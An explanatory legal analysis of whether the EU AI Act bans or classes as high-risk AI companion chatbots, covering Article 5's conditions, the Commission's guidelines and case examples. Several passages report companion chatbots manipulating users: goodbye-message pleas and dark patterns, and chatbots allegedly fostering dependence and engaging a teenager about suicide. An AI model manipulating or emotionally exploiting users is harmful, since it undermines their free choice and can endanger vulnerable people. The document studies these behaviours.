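# Claims that the EU AI Act bans AI companion chatbots or classes them as high-risk

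## The two claims and the parts of the AI Act they rely on

Companion chatbots are AI systems that companies design or market for an ongoing personal relationship with the user, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are examples. In the European Union these products fall under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU's legislators amended it in July 2026.

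The first claim is that the Act bans companion chatbots that manipulate their users. The second is that it classes companion chatbots as high-risk, which would allow them on the market but hold their makers to strict requirements.

Both claims also have qualified versions. The qualified ban claim is that Article 5 of the Act, which lists prohibited practices, covers a companion chatbot only if every condition of a ban is met. Short accounts often omit two of those conditions. The practice must have the objective or effect of substantially changing a person's behaviour in a way that undermines free choice (lawyers call this material distortion), and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The qualified high-risk claim is that a companion chatbot becomes high-risk if a particular feature or purpose, such as inferring emotions from a user's face or voice, brings it under Article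 6.

### What counts as a companion chatbot

The US Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) defines a chatbot as a program that simulates human conversation by generating responses to a user's prompts. Such programs have existed for about 60 years, but companion chatbots are a recent type. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes them as chatbots that run on large language models and offer personalised, emotionally engaging interaction. Users can customise the character and may grow strongly attached to it.

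In a May 2026 publication, Negreiro and Anaç write that the EU has no specific legislation on AI companions, although the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and the General Data Protection Regulation may apply. In September 2026, the Commission proposed rules on children and AI companions, but they are not yet law.

Other reports define companions by their features. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) says that companions adapt to the user's preferences and emotional state, seek out and sustain contact (for instance by starting conversations and remembering earlier ones), and present themselves as near-persons, with names, voices and expressions of care. On this basis AIBM separates Replika and Character.AI from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer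 organisation BEUC produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po, lists similar features: memory, mirroring of the user's feelings, human-like design and constant availability. BEUC's testers tried Replika and Character.AI, but also My AI, the assistant inside the messaging app Snapchat, which fits the category less clearly.

Companion chatbots are hard to separate from other chatbots in practice, because people also form relationships with assistants that aren't marketed as companions. Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the International AI Safety Report, said in Spotmedia's *AI chatbots are not our friends* that "even ordinary chatbots can become companions." A study for Virginia's legislature found no meaningful policy distinction between products marketed as companions and other chatbots that people use that way, because the documented cases of harm generally involved people who turned to a chatbot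 for intimate or romantic interaction or for mental health support (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2026).

This blurring affects the two claims about the AI Act differently. The bans in Article 5 apply to any AI system, whether its provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) offers it for one purpose or many. They therefore apply to a general assistant that becomes someone's confidant just as they do to Replika. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a general-purpose chatbot, whose provider should build in safeguards before release so that the chatbot does not manipulate users and cause them significant harm. High-risk status often depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so marketing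 can matter a good deal there.

### How the ban claim appears in print

The most quotable version comes from the children's rights foundation 5Rights, whose article *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* followed the start of the bans on 2 February 2025 and the Commission's guidelines two days later. It paraphrases Article 5 as a ban on AI systems that "exploit the vulnerabilities of age". This leaves out the conditions of material distortion and significant harm, so a reader would take any exploitation of a child's vulnerability to be banned.

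Later in the article, 5Rights reports that the guidelines identify systems that mimic human interaction, including chatbots, as particularly harmful to children because they can foster emotional dependency and lead to real-world harm. This passage presents harm as a reason for concern, not as something an authority would have to establish. A reader who combines it with the headline could easily conclude that the Act bans companion chatbots, but the article never says so. It also acknowledges "significant gaps", including that the Act does not require companies to design AI with children's best interests in mind.

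A second example is *Prohibited practices*, an undated web page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which the agency wrote or updated after the guidelines appeared in all EU languages in July 2025. The page has a short table of the bans. Under harmful manipulation, it lists chatbots that promote self-harm to users or incentivise violence. Read alone, that entry has no conditions, though readers can infer the harm from the example. Under exploitation of vulnerabilities, the table lists an AI-powered toy that encourages children to complete risky challenges. This entry keeps the harm condition by requiring that the challenges be likely to cause significant physical harm.

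The text around the table is stricter than the table. The agency explains that a system is prohibited only if it meets all the conditions, and that each case needs its own assessment. But its list of conditions for the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities wrongly repeats the list for the ban on manipulation, including the requirement of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. In the Commission's own overview, the ban on exploitation has no such requirement and applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Someone relying on the German page would therefore think the protection of children is narrower than it is, while 5Rights invites the opposite error.

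News reports simplify further. In February 2025, BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* said that websites would not be allowed to use AI to trick users into spending money. The report mentions the trickery but omits the threshold of harm, which a trick that costs someone a few euros would be unlikely to meet.

None of these three publishers wrote that the Act bans companion chatbots, or even that it bans all manipulative ones. That stronger claim arises when a reader combines a shortened account of Article 5 with a separate warning about chatbots. Authors who address companions directly tend to hedge. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship*, by BEUC and its partners, says Article 5 has limited applicability to companions because it is uncertain which practices count as manipulative or deceptive. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law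 firm Arthur Cox, lists companionship systems that make users more engaged without manipulating them among those unlikely to cause significant harm. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* says that the Act "may sanction" blatant manipulation but that companions are not high-risk systems. The first statement is suitably careful, but the second is too categorical, because a companion that reads its user's face could be high-risk.

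*EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in January 2026 European lawmakers pressed the Commission to use existing digital laws against the risks companion chatbots pose to minors, and questioned weak enforcement of the AI Act. Spotmedia reports that dozens of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider restrictions on companion-type services. These requests suggest that not everyone involved believed the Act already banned the products.

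### Four levels that can overlap

Both claims place companion chatbots at one of the four risk levels that the Commission uses to describe the Act. The top level is practices with unacceptable risk, which Article 5 prohibits. The second is high-risk systems, which providers may sell if they meet a set of requirements. Article 6 classes a system as high-risk either through the EU product-safety legislation listed in Annex I or through Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas such as biometrics, education and employment. The third level carries transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Everything else carries minimal or no risk, and the Act leaves it unregulated apart from voluntary codes of conduct.

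One product can fall under several of the AI Act's risk levels at once, because the levels attach to different things. Article 5 concerns a practice and, for manipulation and exploitation, its effects on people. Article 6 mostly concerns what a system is for. Article 50 concerns certain functions, such as conversing with people or generating content.

Article 50 applies to a companion chatbot that infers its user's mood from a webcam, because the chatbot converses with a person. Because it also infers emotions from biometric data, the European Commission counts it as high-risk unless the separate ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools covers it. Private use at home does not change that status. A person who uses the chatbot for purely personal purposes has no duties as a deployer (the Act's word for a professional user), but the provider still has its own duties. If the chatbot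 also manipulated users and met the remaining conditions of Article 5, it would be illegal even if it complied with the high-risk requirements.

Refuting one claim does not establish the other. A companion chatbot that escapes the bans is not automatically high-risk, and one that falls outside Annex III may still be banned. It may also break data protection or consumer law, which the Act leaves in place.

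### What weight the 2025 guidelines carry

Much of the argument about chatbots and Article 5 relies on the Commission's guidelines and their examples, which Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue. The guidelines tell national authorities and companies how the Commission interprets the bans, but they are not binding. The Commission says this in paragraph 5 of the February 2025 text and adds that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. In paragraph 7 it describes the examples as only indicative, because every case needs its own assessment.

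The Commission's description of a chatbot as prohibited or harmless is evidence of how authorities are likely to act, but the Court of Justice could still decide otherwise. Under Article 99, member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they lay down and apply penalties. A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

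The guidelines also have two dates, which causes some confusion. On 4 February 2025 the Commission approved only the content of a draft. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) explains that formal adoption would wait for the translations, and that the guidelines would become applicable only on adoption. The Commission formally adopted them at the end of July 2025.

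There is no sign that the Commission changed the substance between the February version and the one dated 29 July 2025. The opening of the July version, including the four risk levels, repeats the February wording. A summary of the adopted version by Marta Fasan of the University of Trento, *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (BioDiritto, 2025), gives the same conditions for both bans and mentions no amendments. Paragraph numbers may still differ between the versions, so it is safest to name the version when citing a paragraph.

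### When each part applies

Many articles about the Act give outdated dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force three days later. The position on 5 December 2026 is as follows.

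| Date | What applies from then | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, with the other original bans in Article 5 | In application |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules on enforcing the bans | In application |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 | In application |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Grace period over |
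| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | In application |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III | Not yet |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under the product legislation in Annex I | Not yet |

People disagree about the bans partly because the rules for enforcing them came eighteen months later. 5Rights could fairly write in 2025 that certain systems were "now illegal", but the means of enforcing the bans were not yet in place, and in May 2026 member states were still designating the responsible authorities.

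The grace period for marking covered only Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as AI-generated. It gave older companion chatbots no extra time to meet the separate duty to let people know that they are talking to a machine.

The two new bans can apply to a companion app that produces pictures, though they have little to do with manipulation. A provider may not market a system intended to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider also may not market a system without reasonable safeguards against such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes on its page about the Act that the 2025 guidelines do not cover these bans.

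No companion chatbot has to meet the high-risk requirements today, even if its features fall under Annex III, because those requirements do not apply yet. Chatbots already on the market when the requirements take effect will have to meet them only if their design changes significantly after that date. Article 5 has no such exemption for older systems.

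## When the ban on manipulation covers a companion chatbot

Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if it meets four conditions. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The other two conditions are material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

In paragraph 61 of its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition. That makes sense, because a case that meets the other four conditions can still fail without it.

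### The four conditions in order

There is rarely any doubt that a commercial companion app meets the first condition. The condition covers the provider that puts the app on the market and any business that deploys it, each within its own responsibilities. Putting the app on the market is enough to meet the condition, so an authority does not have to wait until people have used it.

The second condition is that the chatbot uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques use stimuli that people cannot consciously perceive, such as an image that flashes by too quickly. Krook (2025) points out in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that this is hard to prove for a chatbot, because users knowingly read its messages. The other two kinds fit chatbots better. The Act does not define purposeful manipulation, but the European Commission understands it as a technique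 that is designed, or objectively aims, to control or influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. Such techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Telling users that they are talking to an AI lowers the risk of deception, but the ban can still apply.

The third condition, material distortion, requires the technique to appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. The European Commission borrows its benchmark from EU consumer law and asks how an average member of the targeted group would react. That benchmark suits companion chatbots poorly because they adapt to each user, so paragraph 81 lets authorities look at the effect on a specific person where manipulation is highly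 personalised.

The fourth condition is significant harm, which can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission suggests judging significance by the harm's severity, its context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm lasts or can be reversed. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify, but a system that encourages people to harm themselves or others meets the condition.

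### What makes the ban easier or harder to apply

The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The European Commission's original proposal for the Act covered only intended distortion of behaviour, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final text added distortion that is merely an effect. The Commission explains in paragraph 69 of its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback if manipulation earns good ratings. The word "purposefully" in Article 5 fits this reading somewhat poorly, and a court might give it more weight.

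The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily. If the chatbot pushes users to exercise without rest or water, and some could foreseeably suffer a heart attack, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend that harm. The ban can apply before anyone is harmed, and even if users noticed the influence but could not resist it.

Other parts of the guidelines, however, limit the ban. In paragraph 57 the European Commission calls for a narrow reading of all the bans, because they interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Incidental manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm. Paragraph 95 lists some: clear information about what the system can and cannot do, user controls, compliance with other laws, and adherence to industry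 standards.

Providers are also not responsible for harm from outside causes they could not foresee. Paragraph 96 gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider does not know about. This exception may protect companion providers less than other providers, because people tell companion chatbots about such events. Once a user has done so, it is harder to argue that the problem lay outside their interactions with the system.

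The ban also does not cover lawful persuasion. A system may appeal to emotions if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves the user free to decide. The European Commission contrasts this with a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A companion chatbot's warmth is therefore not, by itself, evidence of manipulation.

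### Two companions in the guidelines

The guidelines contain two examples of companion apps that look much alike and come out differently.

| | Paragraph 88 | Paragraph 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions | Human-like, with computing that responds to or simulates emotion |
| Effect on users | Emotional dependence and addiction-like behaviour | More engagement |
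| Harm | Potentially suicidal behaviour and risks to other people | Serious harm, unhealthy attachment and dependency are not reasonably likely |
| Role in the guidelines | Illustrates psychological harm | Illustrates a system outside the ban |

Both apps seem human and use emotion to hold the user's attention, but they differ in the harm they are likely to cause. Another example in paragraph 134 confirms that this difference matters. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is also outside the ban, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Since even a covert technique can be lawful when it is not likely to cause significant harm, a friendly personality can be too.

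Paragraph 88 is easy to overinterpret. It appears in a passage about types of harm, and the European Commission writes only that the app is "potentially causing significant harms", which is looser than the Act's requirement that harm be reasonably likely. An authority would still have to check every condition of the ban. The guidelines also give no measure of when engagement becomes dependence, such as hours of use or distress when the service is unavailable. Most disputes about real products would probably depend on that question.

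### Goodbye messages as a test case

Companion apps often answer a goodbye with a plea to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often this happens and whether it works. They audited six popular apps, with the language model GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the reply.

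They collected 200 replies per app. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to about 31%.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion chatbot, said goodbye and received one of six randomly assigned replies. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

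| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

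Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra engagement, while enjoyment and guilt did not. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

The first condition for applying Article 5(1)(a) to these messages is straightforward for at least two of the apps, because BEUC and its partners tested Replika and Character.AI as products operating in the EU.

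An authority could probably show the second condition too. The replies come just after users say they are leaving, and they press users to stay. Because the messages are in plain view, they are not subliminal techniques under the Act, though De Freitas and colleagues make that comparison. They fit purposeful manipulation better, and a line such as "I exist solely for you" could also count as deceptive. The study does not establish whether developers wrote this behaviour into the apps or the models learned it in training, but on the Commission's reading either could suffice. A provider would struggle to argue that the behaviour is incidental if its app does it after more than half of all goodbyes.

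Material distortion is less certain. De Freitas and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so their study is good evidence that the messages changed what people did. They also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, which suggests people stayed longer than they had planned. But the influence must be substantial, and the largest average effect was 82 extra seconds. A provider would argue that someone who asks what the chatbot was going to tell them has made a free choice.

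Significant harm is the hardest condition to prove. The study did not measure psychological harm, and a minute and a half of extra chat does not come close to the threshold. An authority would need evidence of harm, such as lost sleep, growing dependence or withdrawal from other people, among users who receive the same pleas night after night. Such a case is possible under the guidelines, because short-term effects can count if they occur frequently. The authority would then have to link the harm to the goodbye messages rather than to the app's other features or the rest of the user's life.

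### Dark patterns across whole apps

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the design of five companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky), not just single messages. They followed a fixed script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription, and recorded dark patterns, which they define as interfaces that manipulate information or choices to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended it.

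In this snapshot from November 2025, the researchers counted 87 dark patterns in how the apps presented information, 100 in how they presented choices and 89 of other kinds. Many concerned money. Apps showed features as available but demanded payment when the user tried them, or put a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X". Other patterns used the user's relationship with the companion. Three apps let users earn higher relationship levels, and Replika showed the companion's avatar in the background of subscription screens. When the researchers told Nomi's character that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

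Rauh and colleagues ask whether such patterns are manipulative techniques under Article 5, but do not settle the question. The European Commission partly answers it in paragraph 139, which treats the dark patterns that the Digital Services Act prohibits on online platforms as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques, when they are likely to cause significant harm.

The evaluation therefore provides evidence for the second condition but little for the fourth, because it examined the apps' design and did not test how users respond. The researchers disagreed about 23 of the 276 patterns, often over where ordinary marketing becomes manipulation, which an authority would also find difficult to decide.

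### Is the harm threshold too high?

Some critics think the threshold leaves the ban with little practical use. Krook applies it to the case of a Belgian man who killed himself after talking for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza. On one reading, the ban would cover such a chatbot, but Krook considers the bar exceptionally high. Someone would have to show that the chatbot purposefully manipulated him, and that the conversations caused the death of a man who was already in despair. Krook also doubts that the Act can prevent harm that builds up over months through exchanges that each seem insignificant.

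The European Commission's guidelines resolve part of this. Krook takes the account of intent from a 2023 draft of the Act's recitals, and in any case the Commission does not require a human to have intended either the manipulation or the harm. It recognises that psychological harm can accumulate and may not be immediately apparent. It requires a plausible causal link, but does not say that the chatbot must be the only cause. A user's existing vulnerability can even make the harm more significant. Krook acknowledges that foreseeability is also becoming easier to show, because cases like the Belgian one are now public knowledge.

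Evidence remains a problem, because an authority would need the conversations, some account of the person's condition before and during them, and a reason to think that the chatbot made a difference. The case of the British teenager Molly Russell, which Krook uses as a comparison, shows that such a finding is possible. Platforms had recommended thousands of images and videos about depression and self-harm to her, and a coroner concluded that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. But the inquest took place in another legal system and did not apply the AI Act.

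BEUC and its partners argue that the significant harm requirement often excludes psychological harm, and they want the Act to recognise damage from dependency without requiring physical harm as well. Their reading of the law is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which list psychological harm as a separate type and mention addictive design that leads to anxiety and depression (paragraph 90).

BEUC's concern is more convincing as a prediction about enforcement. The European Commission concedes that psychological harm is harder to measure, and its companion example includes suicidal behaviour as well as dependence. It is unclear how an authority would treat an app that leaves an adult isolated and anxious but physically safe. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds the overall threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective. The ban seems usable against a companion that encourages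 self-harm, but much weaker against ordinary tactics for keeping users in the chat.

### Who enforces the ban

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, using powers from the AI Act and from the EU's general system for checking products. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, including the user, a relative or a consumer organisation.

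If a case involves more than one country, as cases about popular apps usually would, the national authority must inform the Commission and the authorities in other EU countries. The Commission then decides, under a common EU procedure, whether the system is a prohibited practice. If it is, the company risks the highest fines in the Act.

Authorities that rely on user complaints may miss the most effective tactics. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people the same kinds of goodbye message and asked how they would respond. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to need the user or role-played restraining them made people more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. Messages hinting that the chatbot had something left to say, which had kept people chatting longest, had no such effect compared with a neutral farewell.

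In 2026, Rauh and colleagues described the AI Act as "yet to be enforced" and called for additional guidelines on companion apps. Italy's data protection authority had already fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in May 2025 under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation, according to BEUC and its partners. The authority found that Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not sufficiently verify users' ages.

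None of those findings required proof that Replika had manipulated anyone or caused significant harm. Similar cases may be possible against other companion apps. Rauh and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Linky and Nomi allowed the companies to use data for "any purpose", which the researchers consider contrary to the Regulation. Consumer law may also apply, since its rules on misleading and aggressive practices do not have the AI Act's threshold of significant harm.

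## When the ban on exploiting age covers a companion chatbot

An authority that cannot prove a manipulative technique may still have a case under Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The conditions of material distortion, significant harm and a plausible causal link still apply.

### How it differs from the ban on manipulation

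Even an openly affectionate companion chatbot could fall under this ban, because the ban does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The authority also does not have to show that the chatbot appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains in paragraph 113 of its 2025 guidelines that children and other protected groups already have less capacity for such decisions and cannot protect themselves as other adults might.

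Under paragraph 103, exploiting a vulnerability means objectively making use of it in a way that harms the person or someone else. The vulnerability can be cognitive, emotional or physical, but it must result from belonging to one of the protected groups. The fact that an app has 15-year-old users therefore proves little by itself. An authority would have to show that the chatbot made use of a vulnerability that results from their age.

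Significant harm may be easier to establish for children than for adults. The types of harm are the same, but the Commission writes in paragraph 115 that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children, and it recommends precaution where the evidence is uncertain.

Some chatbots could fall under both bans. Under paragraph 125, authorities should choose between them based on the dominant aspect of the exploitation. If the practice works on people regardless of their vulnerabilities, the manipulation ban takes precedence, and the authority considers the particular effects on vulnerable users under that ban. If the system targets a protected group or aims to exploit that group's vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b) applies. So if an app sends a plea to stay to every user who says goodbye, that practice would belong under the manipulation ban, even if many of those users are teenagers.

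Many companion apps are harder to classify because they have users of all ages and adapt to each one. In paragraph 112, the Commission illustrates Article 5(1)(b) with a chatbot for the general public that detects discontent among its migrant users and pushes them towards extremist views. The example falls under the ban even though the provider did not build the chatbot for migrants. By the same logic, a companion for all ages could fall under the ban if it detects that a user is a child and exploits that. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the design merely affects children more strongly than adults, because paragraph 103 requires only objective use of a vulnerability, while paragraph 125 refers to targeting and aims.

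### Why loneliness is not enough

Loneliness is perhaps the most obvious weakness for a companion chatbot to exploit, but in paragraph 109 the European Commission says it is not a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone can experience it. That category covers only people with a particular legal status or those in a vulnerable social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty or ethnic minorities. Temporary circumstances like unemployment or heavy debt may also qualify. The Commission adds that the manipulation ban may cover the exploitation of loneliness.

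Only the manipulation ban therefore protects a lonely 40-year-old with a secure income and no disability, and an authority would have to prove that the chatbot used a prohibited technique. Article 5(1)(b) protects a lonely 14-year-old because of age, and the authority can still consider the loneliness when it assesses the harm. The Commission reasons similarly about older people in paragraph 117, noting that isolation can amplify a manipulative effect.

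The ban may protect some adults because of a disability when loneliness alone would not be enough. Paragraph 108 counts long-term mental impairments as disabilities, so a person with lasting severe depression might qualify, but someone going through an unhappy month would not. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

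The ban also protects older users, but the Commission refers to people whose cognitive capacities have declined or who struggle with complex technology, not to everyone above a certain age. Most of its examples involve money, such as scams and unnecessary insurance, but one involves a care robot that forces an older person into activities and causes serious psychological harm. A companion app that drew a confused widower into spending his savings on virtual gifts could well fall under the ban, while an app he simply enjoyed talking to every evening would not.

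### What the guidelines say about children

For this ban, a child is anyone under 18. The European Commission writes in paragraph 105 that children have a limited ability to judge what is real and what intentions lie behind an AI system's behaviour. It adds that their cognitive and emotional immaturity makes them particularly likely to become attached to AI, and so more susceptible to manipulation, exploitation and addictive behaviour.

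One example in that paragraph is a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and gives out personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. That description could also fit some companion apps. The Commission says the possible consequences include lost sleep, poor concentration, worse school results and social difficulties. It adds that the ban covers only practices that seriously harm children, not games, toys or learning apps in general.

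Paragraph 116 addresses companions more directly, describing a system with a human-like design that simulates emotional responses to children. Such a system can exploit children's vulnerabilities in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment, manipulates how long they use it and distorts their understanding of human relationships. The Commission says this could damage their empathy and emotional regulation and cause anxiety and dependence on the service. It cites research including a study of mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika.

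This is the strongest support in the guidelines for the claim that the AI Act bans companions aimed at children. It describes the vulnerability, the changed behaviour and the harm together, and requires neither physical injury nor suicidal behaviour. But, as in paragraph 88, the guidelines use looser wording than the Act, stating that such a system "can" exploit children and "may" harm them.

The same paragraph ends by allowing providers to pursue engagement in legitimate ways if they respect children's autonomy and safety and do not cause significant harm. The Commission contrasts this with "deliberate addictive and exploitative design features". The word "deliberate" is hard to reconcile with paragraph 113, where the Commission says intent is not necessary. A provider could argue that its chatbot learned to be clingy by accident, but that argument would be weaker once the provider knew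 about the effect and left it alone. In paragraph 110 the Commission takes a similar view of providers who know that their systems unlawfully discriminate against people in a specific socio-economic situation and are likely to cause them significant harm, but do nothing to correct it.

The 5Rights headline that systems exploiting children's vulnerabilities are "now illegal" is therefore true of systems that meet every condition. A homework helper with a cheerful personality does not meet them all, and neither does a companion that a teenager uses occasionally without coming to harm.

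### An example that the Commission later contradicted

Paragraph 116 also shows that an example in the guidelines can settle little about what the Act bans. Its first example is AI systems that people use to generate child sexual abuse material and to develop strategies for grooming and sexually extorting children. The Commission wrote that these were likely to cause serious harm, so a reader could easily conclude that Article 5(1)(b) already banned AI tools that generate such material.

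Fifteen months later, in its first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission concluded that neither the manipulation ban nor the exploitation ban covers systems that produce abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. It reasoned that these systems do not manipulate children or other victims into harmful behaviour (paragraph 57). The harm is grave, but it does not result from a change in the victim's behaviour.

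The two documents conflict less than they first appear to. The 2025 example appears in a passage about harm, which is only one of the conditions for the ban. It also mentions grooming and extortion, in which an offender does try to change a child's behaviour. Even so, the Commission had used the example to illustrate the ban, and later found that the ban largely did not cover it.

Closing the gap required new legislation. Digital Watch's *Europe aims to tighten AI rules and personal data standards* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, proposed a prohibition matching Parliament's after the chatbot Grok produced millions of non-consensual intimate images. The resulting ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

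The companion example in paragraph 116 is easier to defend, because a child who grows attached to a chatbot and spends more and more time with it has changed their behaviour. The reasoning in the 2026 review does not weaken it.

### The Character.AI case

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother sued the company in a US federal court that October. She alleged that he had become dependent on the service and withdrawn from his ordinary life, and that a chatbot playing a fictional character had engaged him in sexual conversations and discussed suicide with him. She brought her claims, which include negligence and product liability, under US law.

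The AI Act could not have applied to these events because they took place outside the EU and the boy died a year before the bans began on 2 February 2025. An EU authority with similar facts would have to examine the service the company has offered in Europe since that date.

The authority would then have to show that the chatbot exploited the boy's age. At 14 he clearly belonged to a protected group, but the company could reply that its characters treat everyone alike, which would suggest that the manipulation ban fits the case better. The authority could counter with evidence of marketing to teenagers, internal research on young users, or conversations in which the chatbot deepened the relationship in response to signs of his age, such as talk of school or parents. Weak age checks would help to show that the company could foresee children using the service, but would not prove exploitation.

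Whether the chatbot materially distorted a boy's behaviour would depend on how that behaviour changed. The change would be substantial if records showed that he had given up sleep, study and seeing friends to stay in the conversation. His family and school could describe the change, and the company's logs could show how closely it followed his use of the service.

His death would count as significant harm, so the dispute would be about what caused it. The company could point to other difficulties in his life, but it would struggle to rely on the exception for outside causes if he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and the chatbot had answered in character. The authority would also look at the company's safeguards and whether they worked for teenagers.

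Unlike a bereaved parent suing for damages, a European authority could act before anyone died if it had evidence that the same design regularly draws vulnerable teenagers into conversations about self-harm.

*Deathly Chatbots under the AI Act*, an article that tests the Character.AI case against Articles 5 and 6, is more pessimistic. It argues that the Act's risk-based structure does not adequately address systems that can influence a user's emotions or behaviour over a long period. This criticism resembles Krook's and is persuasive for slow harms such as isolation. It is less persuasive for the facts alleged in Florida, because the ban could apply if an authority proved comparable facts in Europe.

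### What the KIDS Act proposal would add

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a more direct approach in the KIDS Act, a regulation on protecting children online. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) writes that the AI Act was not designed to deal with people forming relationships with conversational AI, and that the proposal addresses this gap.

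Article 14 of the proposal covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" accessible to minors. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". As Roeingh describes this duty, an authority would have to prove that dependence is likely, but would not also have to prove significant harm.

Another rule would, by default, stop a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. The Commission explains in recital 32 that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. The rule has an exception for safety. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening. A chatbot that could not use this information the next morning might miss a warning sign. The exception is sensible, but to use it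 a provider would need to keep some record of troubling conversations, which are often the most sensitive ones.

Providers would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, but micro and small companies would be exempt from monitoring. Social networks, video platforms and games that contain such a chatbot could not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

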